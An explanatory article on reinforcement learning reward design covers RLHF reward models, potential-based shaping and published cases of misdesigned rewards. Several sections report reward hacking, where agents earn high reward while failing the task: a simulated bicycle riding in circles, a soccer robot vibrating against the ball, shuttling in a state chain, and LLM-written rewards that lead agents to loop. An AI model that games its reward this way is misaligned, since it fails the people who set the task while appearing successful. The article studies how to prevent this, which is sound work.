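# Interface design and reward shaping as ways for people to guide reinforcement learning agents

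## What a learning agent optimises and where people can influence it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number, and somebody has to decide what earns it. People can use that decision to steer the agent in two main ways. They can write extra rewards into the program to guide the agent towards the goal, which researchers call reward shaping. Or they can watch the agent and judge its behaviour through an interface, such as a button, a slider or a question about two video clips, that turns their judgements into numbers. Researchers have tried both methods on simulated bicycles, kitchen robots and chatbots, and the same few terms describe all of these cases.

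### States, rewards and returns

A robot stands in a corridor of four squares, A, B, C and D, with a charging dock on D. The square it stands on is its state. It has two actions, left and right (going left on A hits the wall and leaves the robot where it is). Its designer gives it a reward of 10 for the step that reaches the dock and 0 for every other step, and the run ends at the dock. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as "always go right" or "always go left". Learning means changing the policy in response to the rewards received.

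The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of its rewards over time with later ones scaled down:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the step taken $t$ steps from now, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that goes straight from A to the dock collects 0, 0 and 10, for a return of $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$. A robot that first wastes two steps gets about 6.6. With $\gamma = 1$ both would get 10, so in this corridor only discounting gives the robot a reason to hurry. An agent with $\gamma = 0$, which researchers call myopic, counts only the reward for its next step, so on A and B a myopic robot has no reason to prefer right to left.

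The designer chooses the discount factor $\gamma$, whose effect depends on how long each time step lasts. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) mentions a system with $\gamma = 0.99$ and time steps of 5 milliseconds. Even with $\gamma$ this close to 1, a reward one second away counted only about 0.134 times as much as an immediate one.

Most algorithms also keep a value function, which estimates the return an agent can expect from each state if it follows a given policy. Under "always go right", the values of A, B and C are 8.1, 9 and 10. Actions can have values too, so from B, going right is worth 9, while going left is worth 7.29 because the robot lands on A with three steps still to go. An agent that knows these action values can pick the action with the higher value on each square. Reward and value are easy to confuse once a person supplies the numbers.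 A spectator who calls out "good" may mean that the last step deserves a reward in itself, or that it is part of a course of action that will turn out well.

The corridor is an episodic task because reaching D ends the run, and reward the robot receives in the next run doesn't count towards this one. A continuing task has no such end, so every action can affect all the reward that follows.

### Task objective and learning objective

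In the corridor so far, what the designer wants and what the robot maximises agree, but they can differ. Knox and Stone distinguish the task objective, which is what the person wants done and the standard by which people finally judge the result, from the learning objective, which is the quantity the algorithm maximises. In their example, the task objective is for a robot to come to its trainer. She rewards every action that fits this goal and withholds reward for the rest. The robot has access only to the learning objective, which could be the expected sum of all the reward she will give in future.

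Suppose that a person stands by the dock and gives the robot 1 for every step to the right and 0 for every step to the left, and that this is the only reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, walking straight from A to the dock earns $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$. A robot that walks to C and then steps back to B and forward to C forever earns about 5.74. No policy earns more, so this robot maximises its learning objective even though it fails the task by never docking.

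If $\gamma$ is 0 and everything else stays the same, including the person's rule for giving praise, a step right is worth 1 and a step left is worth 0 on every square. The robot therefore goes right three times and docks.

Knox and Stone distinguish two kinds of optimal policy. A policy that maximises the return is MDP optimal, after the Markov decision process, which describes a task mathematically by its states, actions, transition probabilities, starting states, rewards and discount factor. A policy that maximises the task objective is task optimal. An agent can therefore disappoint its trainer either because the algorithm has not yet maximised the learning objective or because the learning objective was a poor choice. More training helps with the first problem but can make the second worse. In the corridor example, a poorly trained robot would sometimes reach the dock by accident, whereas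 a fully trained one never would. For the same reason, a rising reward curve is weak evidence that the task is going well. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns high reward in a way that fails the task objective, even if the agent, like the corridor robot, has no intent to cheat.

### Two meanings of "shaping"

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*, a study of training with zoo animals, describes it as the differential reinforcement of successive approximations to a target response, and traces the word to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's article "How to Teach Animals". To get a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall, Skinner first fed it whenever it turned slightly towards the spot. Once it turned often, he fed it only when it moved towards the spot, then only when it came closer, and finally only when its beak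 touched the spot. An untrained pigeon might never peck the spot by chance, so a trainer who rewarded only pecks might never have one to reward.

In machine learning the word usually means adding a reward. The programmer leaves the task's own reward $R$ in place and adds a shaping reward $F$, so that the agent learns from

$$R' = R + F$$

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) use "shaping" to mean adding rewards to those the task already provides, and they work out which additions leave the best policy unchanged. The motive is much the same as Skinner's in training animals. A robot rewarded only for reaching a distant dock may wander for a very long time before it learns anything, and small rewards for progress can help it learn sooner.

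Skinner stopped rewarding the early approximations as soon as the pigeon had mastered them. But in machine learning, a shaping reward typically remains part of the total reward throughout training, so the agent can keep collecting it. In the best-known example of this going wrong, an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles because its designers had rewarded it for heading towards the goal.

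Some work on human trainers uses "shaping" in Skinner's sense. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, define shaping as interactive training through positive and negative signals, and they stress that their system, TAMER, does not combine the trainer's signal with a reward from the environment. In their later article they call such signals human reward, meaning a person's approval or disapproval expressed as a number. Human reward can be an agent's only reward. It becomes a shaping reward in the machine-learning sense when a designer adds it to the task's existing reward.

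### From a judgement to a policy update

A shaping reward written by a programmer goes directly into the formula. A spectator's opinion must first pass through several stages, each of which involves a design choice. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes this process formally. One of its running examples is a household robot that has to learn its new owners' preferences. An owner might think, for instance, that the robot handled the glasses too roughly.

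Before the owner can judge the robot's behaviour, the system has to choose which behaviour to show. It can sample at random from what the robot did, or look for cases where the owner's answer would be most informative. The designer also decides whether the owner judges a single action, a few seconds of behaviour, a whole run, or the robot's conduct in general.

The owner then sees the behaviour through a display, the part of the interface that shows what the agent did, knows or intends. Its designer has to choose between what Metz and colleagues call fidelity and comprehensibility. A complete log of joint angles would be faithful, but no owner could judge the behaviour from it. A short clip from one camera is easy to judge but leaves out whatever happened outside the frame.

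A system can ask its owner to rate its behaviour or wait for the owner to volunteer a rating. Asking lets the designer know which behaviour the ratings cover. When the system waits, the owner also decides what to rate, and silence is ambiguous because the owner may agree or may be absent. Metz and colleagues note that people who click an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down tend to have felt strongly about the answer, which matters to any company that trains on such clicks, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025.

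The owner answers through an input channel, the part of the interface that carries messages from the person to the agent. It may be a pair of buttons, a slider from 1 to 5, a choice between two clips or a microphone. The designer decides whether the owner judges one piece of behaviour by itself or compares it with another, and how many grades of approval the owner can give. An owner who thinks "right shelf, but too rough" can say both things into a microphone but can express only one of them with a pair of buttons.

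The interface records a raw measurement, which a translation step must turn into a number attached to a particular behaviour. For a slider, this can be trivial because the setting is already a number. For a spoken complaint, the designer might use a sentiment classifier, a program that sorts text by tone, to get −1, 0 or +1.

It is hard to attach the number to the right behaviour because people need time to react, and by the time the owner presses the button the robot may be several actions further on. TAMER therefore spreads each signal over several recent actions, weighted by how probable a delay of that length is. When no signal arrives, it leaves its estimate of what the trainer approves of unchanged instead of recording a score of zero, because, as Knox and Stone point out, the trainer may have stopped paying attention or even left.

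Finally, the learning algorithm uses the number to change the policy. Broadly, it makes actions more likely if they led to a better return than expected and less likely if they led to a worse one. The designer still has to choose the discount factor and decide whether to use the number as the reward, combine it with the task's existing reward, or use it as training data for a model of the owner. As the corridor example showed, the discount factor alone can determine whether praise for good steps produces a robot that docks.

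### Reward models and comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which makes it impractical for a person to supply the reward directly. The paper proposes a reward model, a second neural network that learns to predict the person's judgements and whose output serves as the agent's reward. The person judges only a small sample of the agent's behaviour, and the model supplies the reward for the rest.

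Three processes run side by side in their method. In the first, the agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the predicted reward. In the second, the system shows a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour. The person can prefer either clip, call them equally good, or decline to compare them. The system stores a preference as a full vote for one clip and a tie as half a vote for each, and discards pairs the person declined to compare. The third process keeps refitting the reward model to all the votes so far.

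To get from votes to rewards, the method needs an assumption about how people choose. Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the predicted rewards summed over each clip. Then the probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_1 - S_2)}}$$

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. The gap between two chess players' ratings gives the odds of a win in the same way. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Because raters make mistakes even on easy questions, Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random a tenth of the time, which caps the probability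 at 95%.

The formula uses only the difference $S_1 - S_2$, so adding the same constant to the reward for every step leaves every prediction about clips of equal length unchanged. No number of such comparisons can therefore establish where zero lies, although in an episodic task the zero point can change which behaviour earns the highest return. In the first corridor, with 10 for reaching the dock and $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose 2 is added to the reward for every step. Docking by the shortest route from A then returns 13.52, while wandering for ever returns 20. Christiano and colleagues rescale the predicted rewards to an average of zero, which fixes a convention but cannot recover the missing zero point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device". It recommends testing one on comparisons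 held back from training, on how well its probabilities match how often people choose each option, and on the behaviour it produces.

These methods are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and most people have met them through chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the basic recipe into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model write replies, score these with the reward model, and use a reinforcement learning algorithm to make high-scoring replies more likely. In the terms of the corridor example, the state is the conversation so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward usually arrives once, when the reply is complete. The learning objective is then largely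 a prediction of which reply a rater would pick, which may not be the reply that serves the user best.

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert places it between instruction tuning, which teaches a model the format of questions and answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use for tasks that a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer. The reward for those tasks comes from the check, so nobody has to compare two replies.

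## How an added reward can change the best behaviour

In DoorKey, a grid-world puzzle, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal square, and it earns nothing until it reaches the goal. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained agents on DoorKey for 3,000 runs each. With only the goal reward, the trained agents succeeded 99.8% of the time on a 5-by-5 grid but 2.3% of the time on an 8-by-8 grid, where random moves rarely get an agent through all three stages. Adding hand-written bonuses for progress raised the success rate on the larger grid to 100%.

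Designers have good reason to add rewards, but the additions don't always help. In FourRooms, another puzzle in the same study, hand-written bonuses lowered the success rate from 27.2% to 17.7%. Some additions only slow learning, while others, like the reward for steps to the right in the corridor, make another behaviour worth more than reaching the goal.

### The bicycle and the soccer robot

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

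The bicycle collects reward while it heads towards the goal, which is about half of each lap. It receives no penalty on the way back, so each lap yields a net gain, and the agent can start another straight away. A repeatable sequence like this, which collects net positive reward without finishing the task, is a reward loop. Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that their reward function encouraged the circling. *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides by Parr (2024), gives a variant in which the designer adds a reward for staying balanced. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the agent may collect more reward by circling upright for ever.

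Ng, Harada and Russell reported a similar case in 1999, which *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) retells. A soccer-playing robot was rewarded for touching the ball, and it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate. Rewarding touches made sense because a robot has to reach the ball to score, but the robot could touch the ball many times in the time it took to score one goal.

Added rewards can also lead to poor behaviour without changing which behaviour is best. In *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills* (2016), a simulated striker collected small rewards for dribbling from far out and for moving to the ball, then stood on the ball. It averaged only 1.7 goals. A second agent had to reach a minimum average reward, which it could not do on the small bonuses alone, so it kept searching until it found scoring. It averaged 74 goals and also earned more reward. Scoring was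 therefore the best behaviour for the first striker too, but its algorithm settled on the bonuses before finding this out. The minimum worked well here, but setting one requires somebody to know how much reward a good player should earn.

### A chain of four states

A small example from *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows exactly when a bonus draws the agent away from the goal. Four states stand in a row, with a goal after the fourth. Each move between neighbouring states gives a reward of −1, and the last move, from the fourth state to the goal, gives 100 instead. To get the agent to the goal faster, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each forward move except the last. Those forward moves now give 2, while a move back still gives −1.

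Without the bonus, the agent has no reason to dawdle. With γ = 0.99, walking from the first state to the goal is worth about 94, and shuttling for ever between the first two states is worth −100. With the bonus, the two returns are

$$G_{\text{finish}} = 2 + 2\gamma + 2\gamma^2 + 100\gamma^3$$

$$G_{\text{shuttle}} = 2 - \gamma + 2\gamma^2 - \gamma^3 + \cdots = \frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Each round trip now makes a profit of about 1. Whether that matters depends on the discount factor γ, on the size of the bonus and on the size of the reward at the goal:

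| Bonus per forward move | Reward at the goal | γ | Finishing | Shuttling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0.99 | 103 | 51 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.999 | 106 | 501 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.99 | 109 | 151 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 1,003 | 501 |

In the first row, the best policy still goes to the goal despite the bonus. Raising γ to 0.999 barely changes the value of finishing, which takes only four moves, but makes the endless shuttle about ten times as valuable. The shuttle becomes the best policy at a γ of roughly 0.995. With a bonus of 5, it is already the best policy at 0.99. If the goal is worth 1,000 and the bonus is 3, the best policy goes to the goal even at 0.999. Without discounting, the shuttle's total reward grows without limit, so no finite reward at the goal can make finishing the better choice.

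In practice, designers often choose γ for reasons unrelated to loops. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, notes that a lower value makes learning more stable but takes the algorithm further from the task objective. For a self-driving car that acts ten times a second, Knox calculates that a reward 23 seconds away keeps a tenth of its value at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.999, a reward 230 seconds away keeps that fraction. Raising γ this way so that the car considers more of the journey also makes every loop with a net gain about ten times as attractive, even if the bonuses caused no trouble in earlier tests. Subtracting 3 from the agent's reward for every step back would remove the gain from the shuttle, which is the idea behind potential-based shaping.

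### Reward functions for driving

The bicycle, the robot and the chain are simple enough that the fault is obvious afterwards. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for similar faults in published research. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied 10 in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing information.

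At least 13 of the 19 papers used rewards that describe how to drive instead of what a drive should achieve. They rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping away from other vehicles or steering straight. Such advice is sometimes bad. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Of the 10 papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the reward for outcomes or argued that it was safe. Only one discussed a drawback, which was that its cars missed the best line around a racetrack because the reward kept them in the middle.

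Knox and colleagues then compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. People would easily judge staying parked to be better. In Knox's worked example, the car that crashes earns 1 for each of four stretches of road and loses 1 for the crash, for a total of 3, while the parked car earns 0. Of the nine published reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

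The bonuses for progress outweigh the penalty for the crash. The car covers each stretch of road only once, so this fault is different from a reward loop. Here the designer can correct the ranking by raising the penalty above 4, which would make staying parked the better choice.

Even when that ranking is right, the reward values determine how much risk is worth taking. Suppose that arriving is worth 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50, which is the right order. A policy that arrives on nine trips in ten and crashes on the other has an expected return of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so it beats staying parked. With these values, driving remains worthwhile until one trip in six ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues calculated the same break-even point for the nine published reward functions and converted it to kilometres per crash. Even the strictest would favour driving over staying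 parked for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as, by a rough estimate, drunk Americans aged 16 or 17 do.

These figures are about the reward functions and don't measure how the trained cars drove. The calculation also leaves out the discounting that nearly all the papers used in training, and one of the nine came from a racing game, where crashes matter less. A designer could also object that a realistic collision penalty would teach a car that still drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves.

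The comparison of drives and the test of risk are two of the eight sanity checks that the paper proposes. Two others test for unsafe shaping and for loopholes. To check a suspected loophole, the designer takes a recorded drive, edits out the bad behaviour while changing as little else as possible, and calculates the return for both versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward function encourages the bad behaviour. The other four checks are only warning signs: an outcome that the reward leaves out, an outcome that it counts twice, a reward tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem. Nine of the 10 papers studied in detail described the problem incompletely.

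Shaping remains popular in driving research. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still considers it effective and says that a bonus for staying near the lane centre can help a car quickly learn to stay on the road. It also warns that combining such a bonus with safety rewards can leave the car crawling behind slow traffic.

### Designing rewards by trial and error

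Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loops in the driving papers. They suspect that the designers had caught any such loops by trial and error, which means training an agent, watching what goes wrong, adjusting the reward and training again. All eight research teams that described their process worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

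This catches faults that show up in the tests, but it can also produce a reward function that works only under the conditions of those tests, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. They studied it in Hungry Thirsty, a grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its task is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. A reward function for this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

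Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did the task. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1). Changing the algorithm had similar effects in a smaller set of 107 reward functions. One reward function gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only thirsty, 0.2 for being only hungry and −0.1 for being both. Agents trained with DDQN, a standard algorithm, spent an average of about 232,000 of a possible one million training steps without hunger. With A2C, another standard algorithm, the average was 107 steps.

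All 107 of those reward functions made the intended behaviour optimal, at least when the food and water were close together. The failure under A2C therefore seems quite different from the circling bicycle's, where the reward itself encouraged the wrong behaviour. A2C failed to find a good policy that the reward function favoured. Trying a second algorithm would reveal this kind of fault, but looking for loops or comparing pairs of drives would not.

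Booth and colleagues also had 30 people design rewards for the same world. All had research experience or substantial coursework in reinforcement learning, and most were PhD students. Each had an hour and could win a $10 bonus if their agent finished in the top ten. All of the available algorithms could learn the task from a plain reward for not being hungry, yet 97% of the participants added shaping.

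Just over half of the participants (53%) submitted a reward function whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout of the grid. Most of these functions worked when food and water were in adjacent corners but failed when they were in opposite corners. The program drew a new layout at random for each agent, so some participants may never have seen a layout in which their function failed. Booth and colleagues also tested for overfitting in the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and whose final choice worked in the easy layouts. For 15 of them (68%), an earlier function did much better than the final one under at least one of three standard algorithms. This test was fairly demanding, because the participants had not been designing for all three algorithms.

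The participants thought aloud as they worked, which helps to explain the errors. Most (83%) ranked the four conditions from best to worst and gave each a number to match. One participant gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty, and −1 to being both. The ranking is quite reasonable, but the best policy under these numbers is to drink for ever. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 on most steps, while one that goes off to eat risks walking back thirsty and losing 1 on every step. Only 30% of the participants remarked on how rewards add up over time.

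One small grid world is weak evidence about professional practice, but people have also added rewards in other tasks. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 11 people tuned a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. Ten chose to give rewards throughout the flight rather than only for the outcome, and they disagreed widely about how much a crash or a tilt should count. The coefficient in the title measures how well a reward function's ranking of behaviour agrees with a person's. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tested whether it helped 11 practitioners choose between reward functions, some of which came from Booth and colleagues' study. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once as a fixed statement of the task and once as a version to tune for learning. The designer can then change the tuned version freely and still judge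 every agent by the same standard.

### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have used language models to do much of this trial and error. In *Eureka* (2023), a language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes a batch of reward functions. The system trains an agent with each one and scores the results with a separate fitness function, which measures success at the task. It then adds the best reward function and a report on its results to the prompt, and the language model writes another batch. This repetition matters because a first attempt may not run. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka matched human experts' rewards in 83% of 29 environments, but it required many full training runs.

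Eureka keeps the measure of success separate from the reward, much as Booth and colleagues advise. Their worry about overfitting still applies, because a search that tests every candidate with one algorithm can pick a reward that suits only that algorithm. Eureka also depends on somebody writing a good fitness function. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) points out that writing one may be no easier than writing the reward. Its system for a racing game uses no fitness function and discards unsuitable rewards based on preferences between examples of driving. Eureka gives the language model only statistics as feedback, such as the average of each part of the reward, whereas *RDA* (2026) also analyses images of what the robot did.

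The searches have become more elaborate since then. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes systems that insert part of one reward function into another, and one that also redesigns what the agent can observe. The searches still take a lot of computation. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) gave each method a budget of 72 reward functions in locomotion tasks and 128 in three other domains. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), each component added to a reward also gives the agent something new to exploit.

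Wang and colleagues, whose DoorKey results opened this section, also studied how such rewards fail. One function written by a language model gave 0.02 for every forward step on the 8-by-8 grid. The agent learned to walk in circles, much as the bicycle had in 1998, and reached the goal in only about 5% of runs. Although the bonus was small, an agent that collected it on every step of a long run would build up a return of nearly 2 at the study's γ of 0.99. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. The other common fault was an error about how the simulator worked, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. A few rewards seemed too small to have any effect.

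To repair these faults, they trained an agent briefly with each new reward function. If the agent's average reward was above 0.5 but it succeeded less than 20% of the time, the program added a warning about possible reward hacking to the language model's next prompt. The model could revise its code up to three times. On 8-by-8 DoorKey, the success rate rose from 58.3% with the first attempt to 97.6% after revision. In KeyCorridor, a related puzzle, it rose from 31.2% to 86.7%, compared with 29.2% for hand-written rewards. In LavaGap, however, agents did better with no added reward (64.4%) than with the revised rewards (54.4%).

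It is less clear that the warnings produced the gains. When Wang and colleagues removed the specific warnings from the prompt but kept a general list of common mistakes, success was still 87.6% on DoorKey and 70.7% on KeyCorridor. With neither the list nor the warnings, it fell to 68.6% and 11.5%. They also ran a stricter comparison, with three language models on both puzzles, that included the list and a full description of the simulator from the first attempt. None of the six differences between first attempt and revision was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A good initial prompt may help more than later revisions, at least on puzzles like these.

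The warnings could also do damage. Wang and colleagues tried the method on simulated running and hopping robots, whose tasks have no end point, so their success rate was always zero. Because their rewards were always high, the program reported possible reward hacking in every round, and the language model kept removing useful bonuses. A test based on whether the return was rising or falling removed the false alarms but did not reliably improve results. For the hopping robot, a longer run with the simulator's standard reward worked better than any of the repairs, with a return of 882 against 525 for the original method on the same number of training runs.

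## Potential-based shaping: added rewards that keep the best behaviour the same

Ng, Harada and Russell, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out how to charge an agent for steps back so that it gains nothing from a reward loop. The designer gives each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is usually higher in states nearer to success. The shaping reward for a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ is the discounted change in that score:

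$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The added reward depends on the action $a$ only through the state it leads to. The designer can choose any potentials, even bad ones, without changing which policies are best.

### Why the added rewards cancel

Suppose that an agent passes through states $s_0$, $s_1$, $s_2$ and so on. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \cdots$$

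The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second takes it away again. The same happens to every potential in the middle of the path, which leaves only the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. If the task never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed bounds, then $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. The total is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whichever route the agent takes. Since this is true of every possible path, it is also true on average, so for any policy $\pi$

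$$V'_\pi(s) = V_\pi(s) - \Phi(s) \qquad\qquad Q'_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Here $V_\pi$ and $Q_\pi$ are the policy's values for states and for actions, and the dash marks the values with shaping. From a given state, shaping shifts every policy's value by the same amount, so the ranking of policies and the gaps between them stay the same. A policy whose return is within 1 of the best with shaping is also within 1 of the best without it.

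### The four-state chain, repaired

In the chain of four states, a flat bonus of 3 for each forward move could make endless shuttling worth more than reaching the goal. To repair it, the designer can give the four states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the rewards become:

| Move | Task reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to second state | −1 | 0.99 × 3 − 0 = 2.97 | 1.97 |
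| Second to third state | −1 | 0.99 × 6 − 3 = 2.94 | 1.94 |
| Third to fourth state | −1 | 0.99 × 9 − 6 = 2.91 | 1.91 |
| Fourth state to goal | 100 | 0 − 9 = −9 | 91 |
| Second state back to first | −1 | 0 − 3 = −3 | −4 |

An agent that steps from the first state to the second and back collects $2.97 - 0.99 \times 3 = 0$ in discounted shaping rewards. From the first state, shuttling for ever is therefore worth −100 and walking to the goal is worth about 94, the same as before anyone added a bonus. From the second state, which has a potential of 3, both values fall by 3, to about 93 for finishing and −103 for shuttling. A higher $\gamma$ can't make shuttling the better choice again, because the shaping reward uses the same $\gamma$ as the return.

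The added rewards still encourage the agent to move towards the goal, as the designer wanted, even before it has first reached the goal. Each of the first three steps forward now gives a reward of almost 2 instead of −1, and the last step subtracts the extra reward.

### Why the potential must be zero where a run ends

Without the deduction of 9 at the moment of success, shaping could change which behaviour is best. When a run stops after $N$ steps, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ has no time to shrink away, and its size depends on where the agent ended up. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. Reaching one earns 0 and reaching the other earns 100, but a careless designer has given the first a potential of 1,000 and the second 10. From a neighbouring state with potential 0, the two moves then earn $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$.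 The agent prefers the wrong ending whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, which covers almost every discount factor people use.

If both end states have a potential of 0, the leftover term vanishes and the second ending is again the better one. Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the shaping reward on the final move, but this fails because the states just before the end can have the same unequal potentials. When a time limit cuts a run short, the state the agent is in at that moment must also count as having potential 0 for that run, although it can keep its usual potential in other runs. When $\gamma$ is 1, the proof also requires every policy to reach an end state eventually.

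The same rule explains what went wrong in the corridor when 2 extra points on every step made wandering better than docking. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a potential of −20 in every state produces those 2 points, since $0.9 \times (-20) + 20 = 2$. But the dock ends the run and should have a potential of 0, so the last step should have added 20 points instead of 2. With that correction, docking from A is worth 28.1 and wandering is worth 20, which is the same gap of 8.1 as in the original task.

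### Other bonuses can be safe in particular tasks

The 1999 theorem also has a converse. If a bonus depends on the state, the action and the next state but isn't a discounted difference of potentials, then there is some environment with the same states and actions in which it makes a worse policy come out best. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is also safe, but it gives the agent no new guidance. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* limits the converse to cases where the designer makes no further assumptions about the environment. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that people sometimes misread the converse as saying that every useful bonus must be potential-based. The flat bonus of 3 in the chain isn't potential-based, and with a goal worth 100 it did no harm at $\gamma = 0.99$, although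 it did at $\gamma = 0.999$.

For an environment whose workings are known, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe the whole set of harmless changes. A new reward function $R'$ keeps the same best actions if somebody can find a number $\Psi(s)$ for each state such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

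holds for every action, with equality for the actions that were best originally and for no others. This allows many more bonuses than the potential-based rule does. But a designer who could check it directly would already know the best actions, and would hardly need to train an agent.

Bahrpeyma reviews several attempts at a compromise, mostly for curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. One method, ADOPS, uses the agent's own value estimates to adjust the bonus at every step so that poor actions don't rank above good ones. This is guaranteed only if training settles on stable policies. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires long exploration, ADOPS kept the benefit of the curiosity bonus, while agents using earlier potential-based corrections did no better than agents with no bonus.

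### A potential is a first guess at the values

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps its estimates of action values in a table. After every step, it moves the entry for the action just taken towards the reward received plus $\gamma$ times the best value in the next state. The entries usually start at zero. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting them at better values.

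The proof compares two learners that go through the same experiences. The first starts with some table $Q$ and receives shaping rewards. The second receives none, but every entry for state $s$ starts higher by $\Phi(s)$. After a step with reward $r$, the first learner's error is

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

and the second learner's error is

$$r + \gamma\big(\Phi(s') + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big) - \big(\Phi(s) + Q(s,a)\big)$$

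These are the same number, so both learners change their entries by the same amount and their tables always differ by $\Phi(s)$. Because $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in a state, it doesn't affect which action looks best. The two learners therefore behave identically under any rule for choosing actions that depends only on differences between action values. This includes all the usual rules, even those that sometimes pick a random action.

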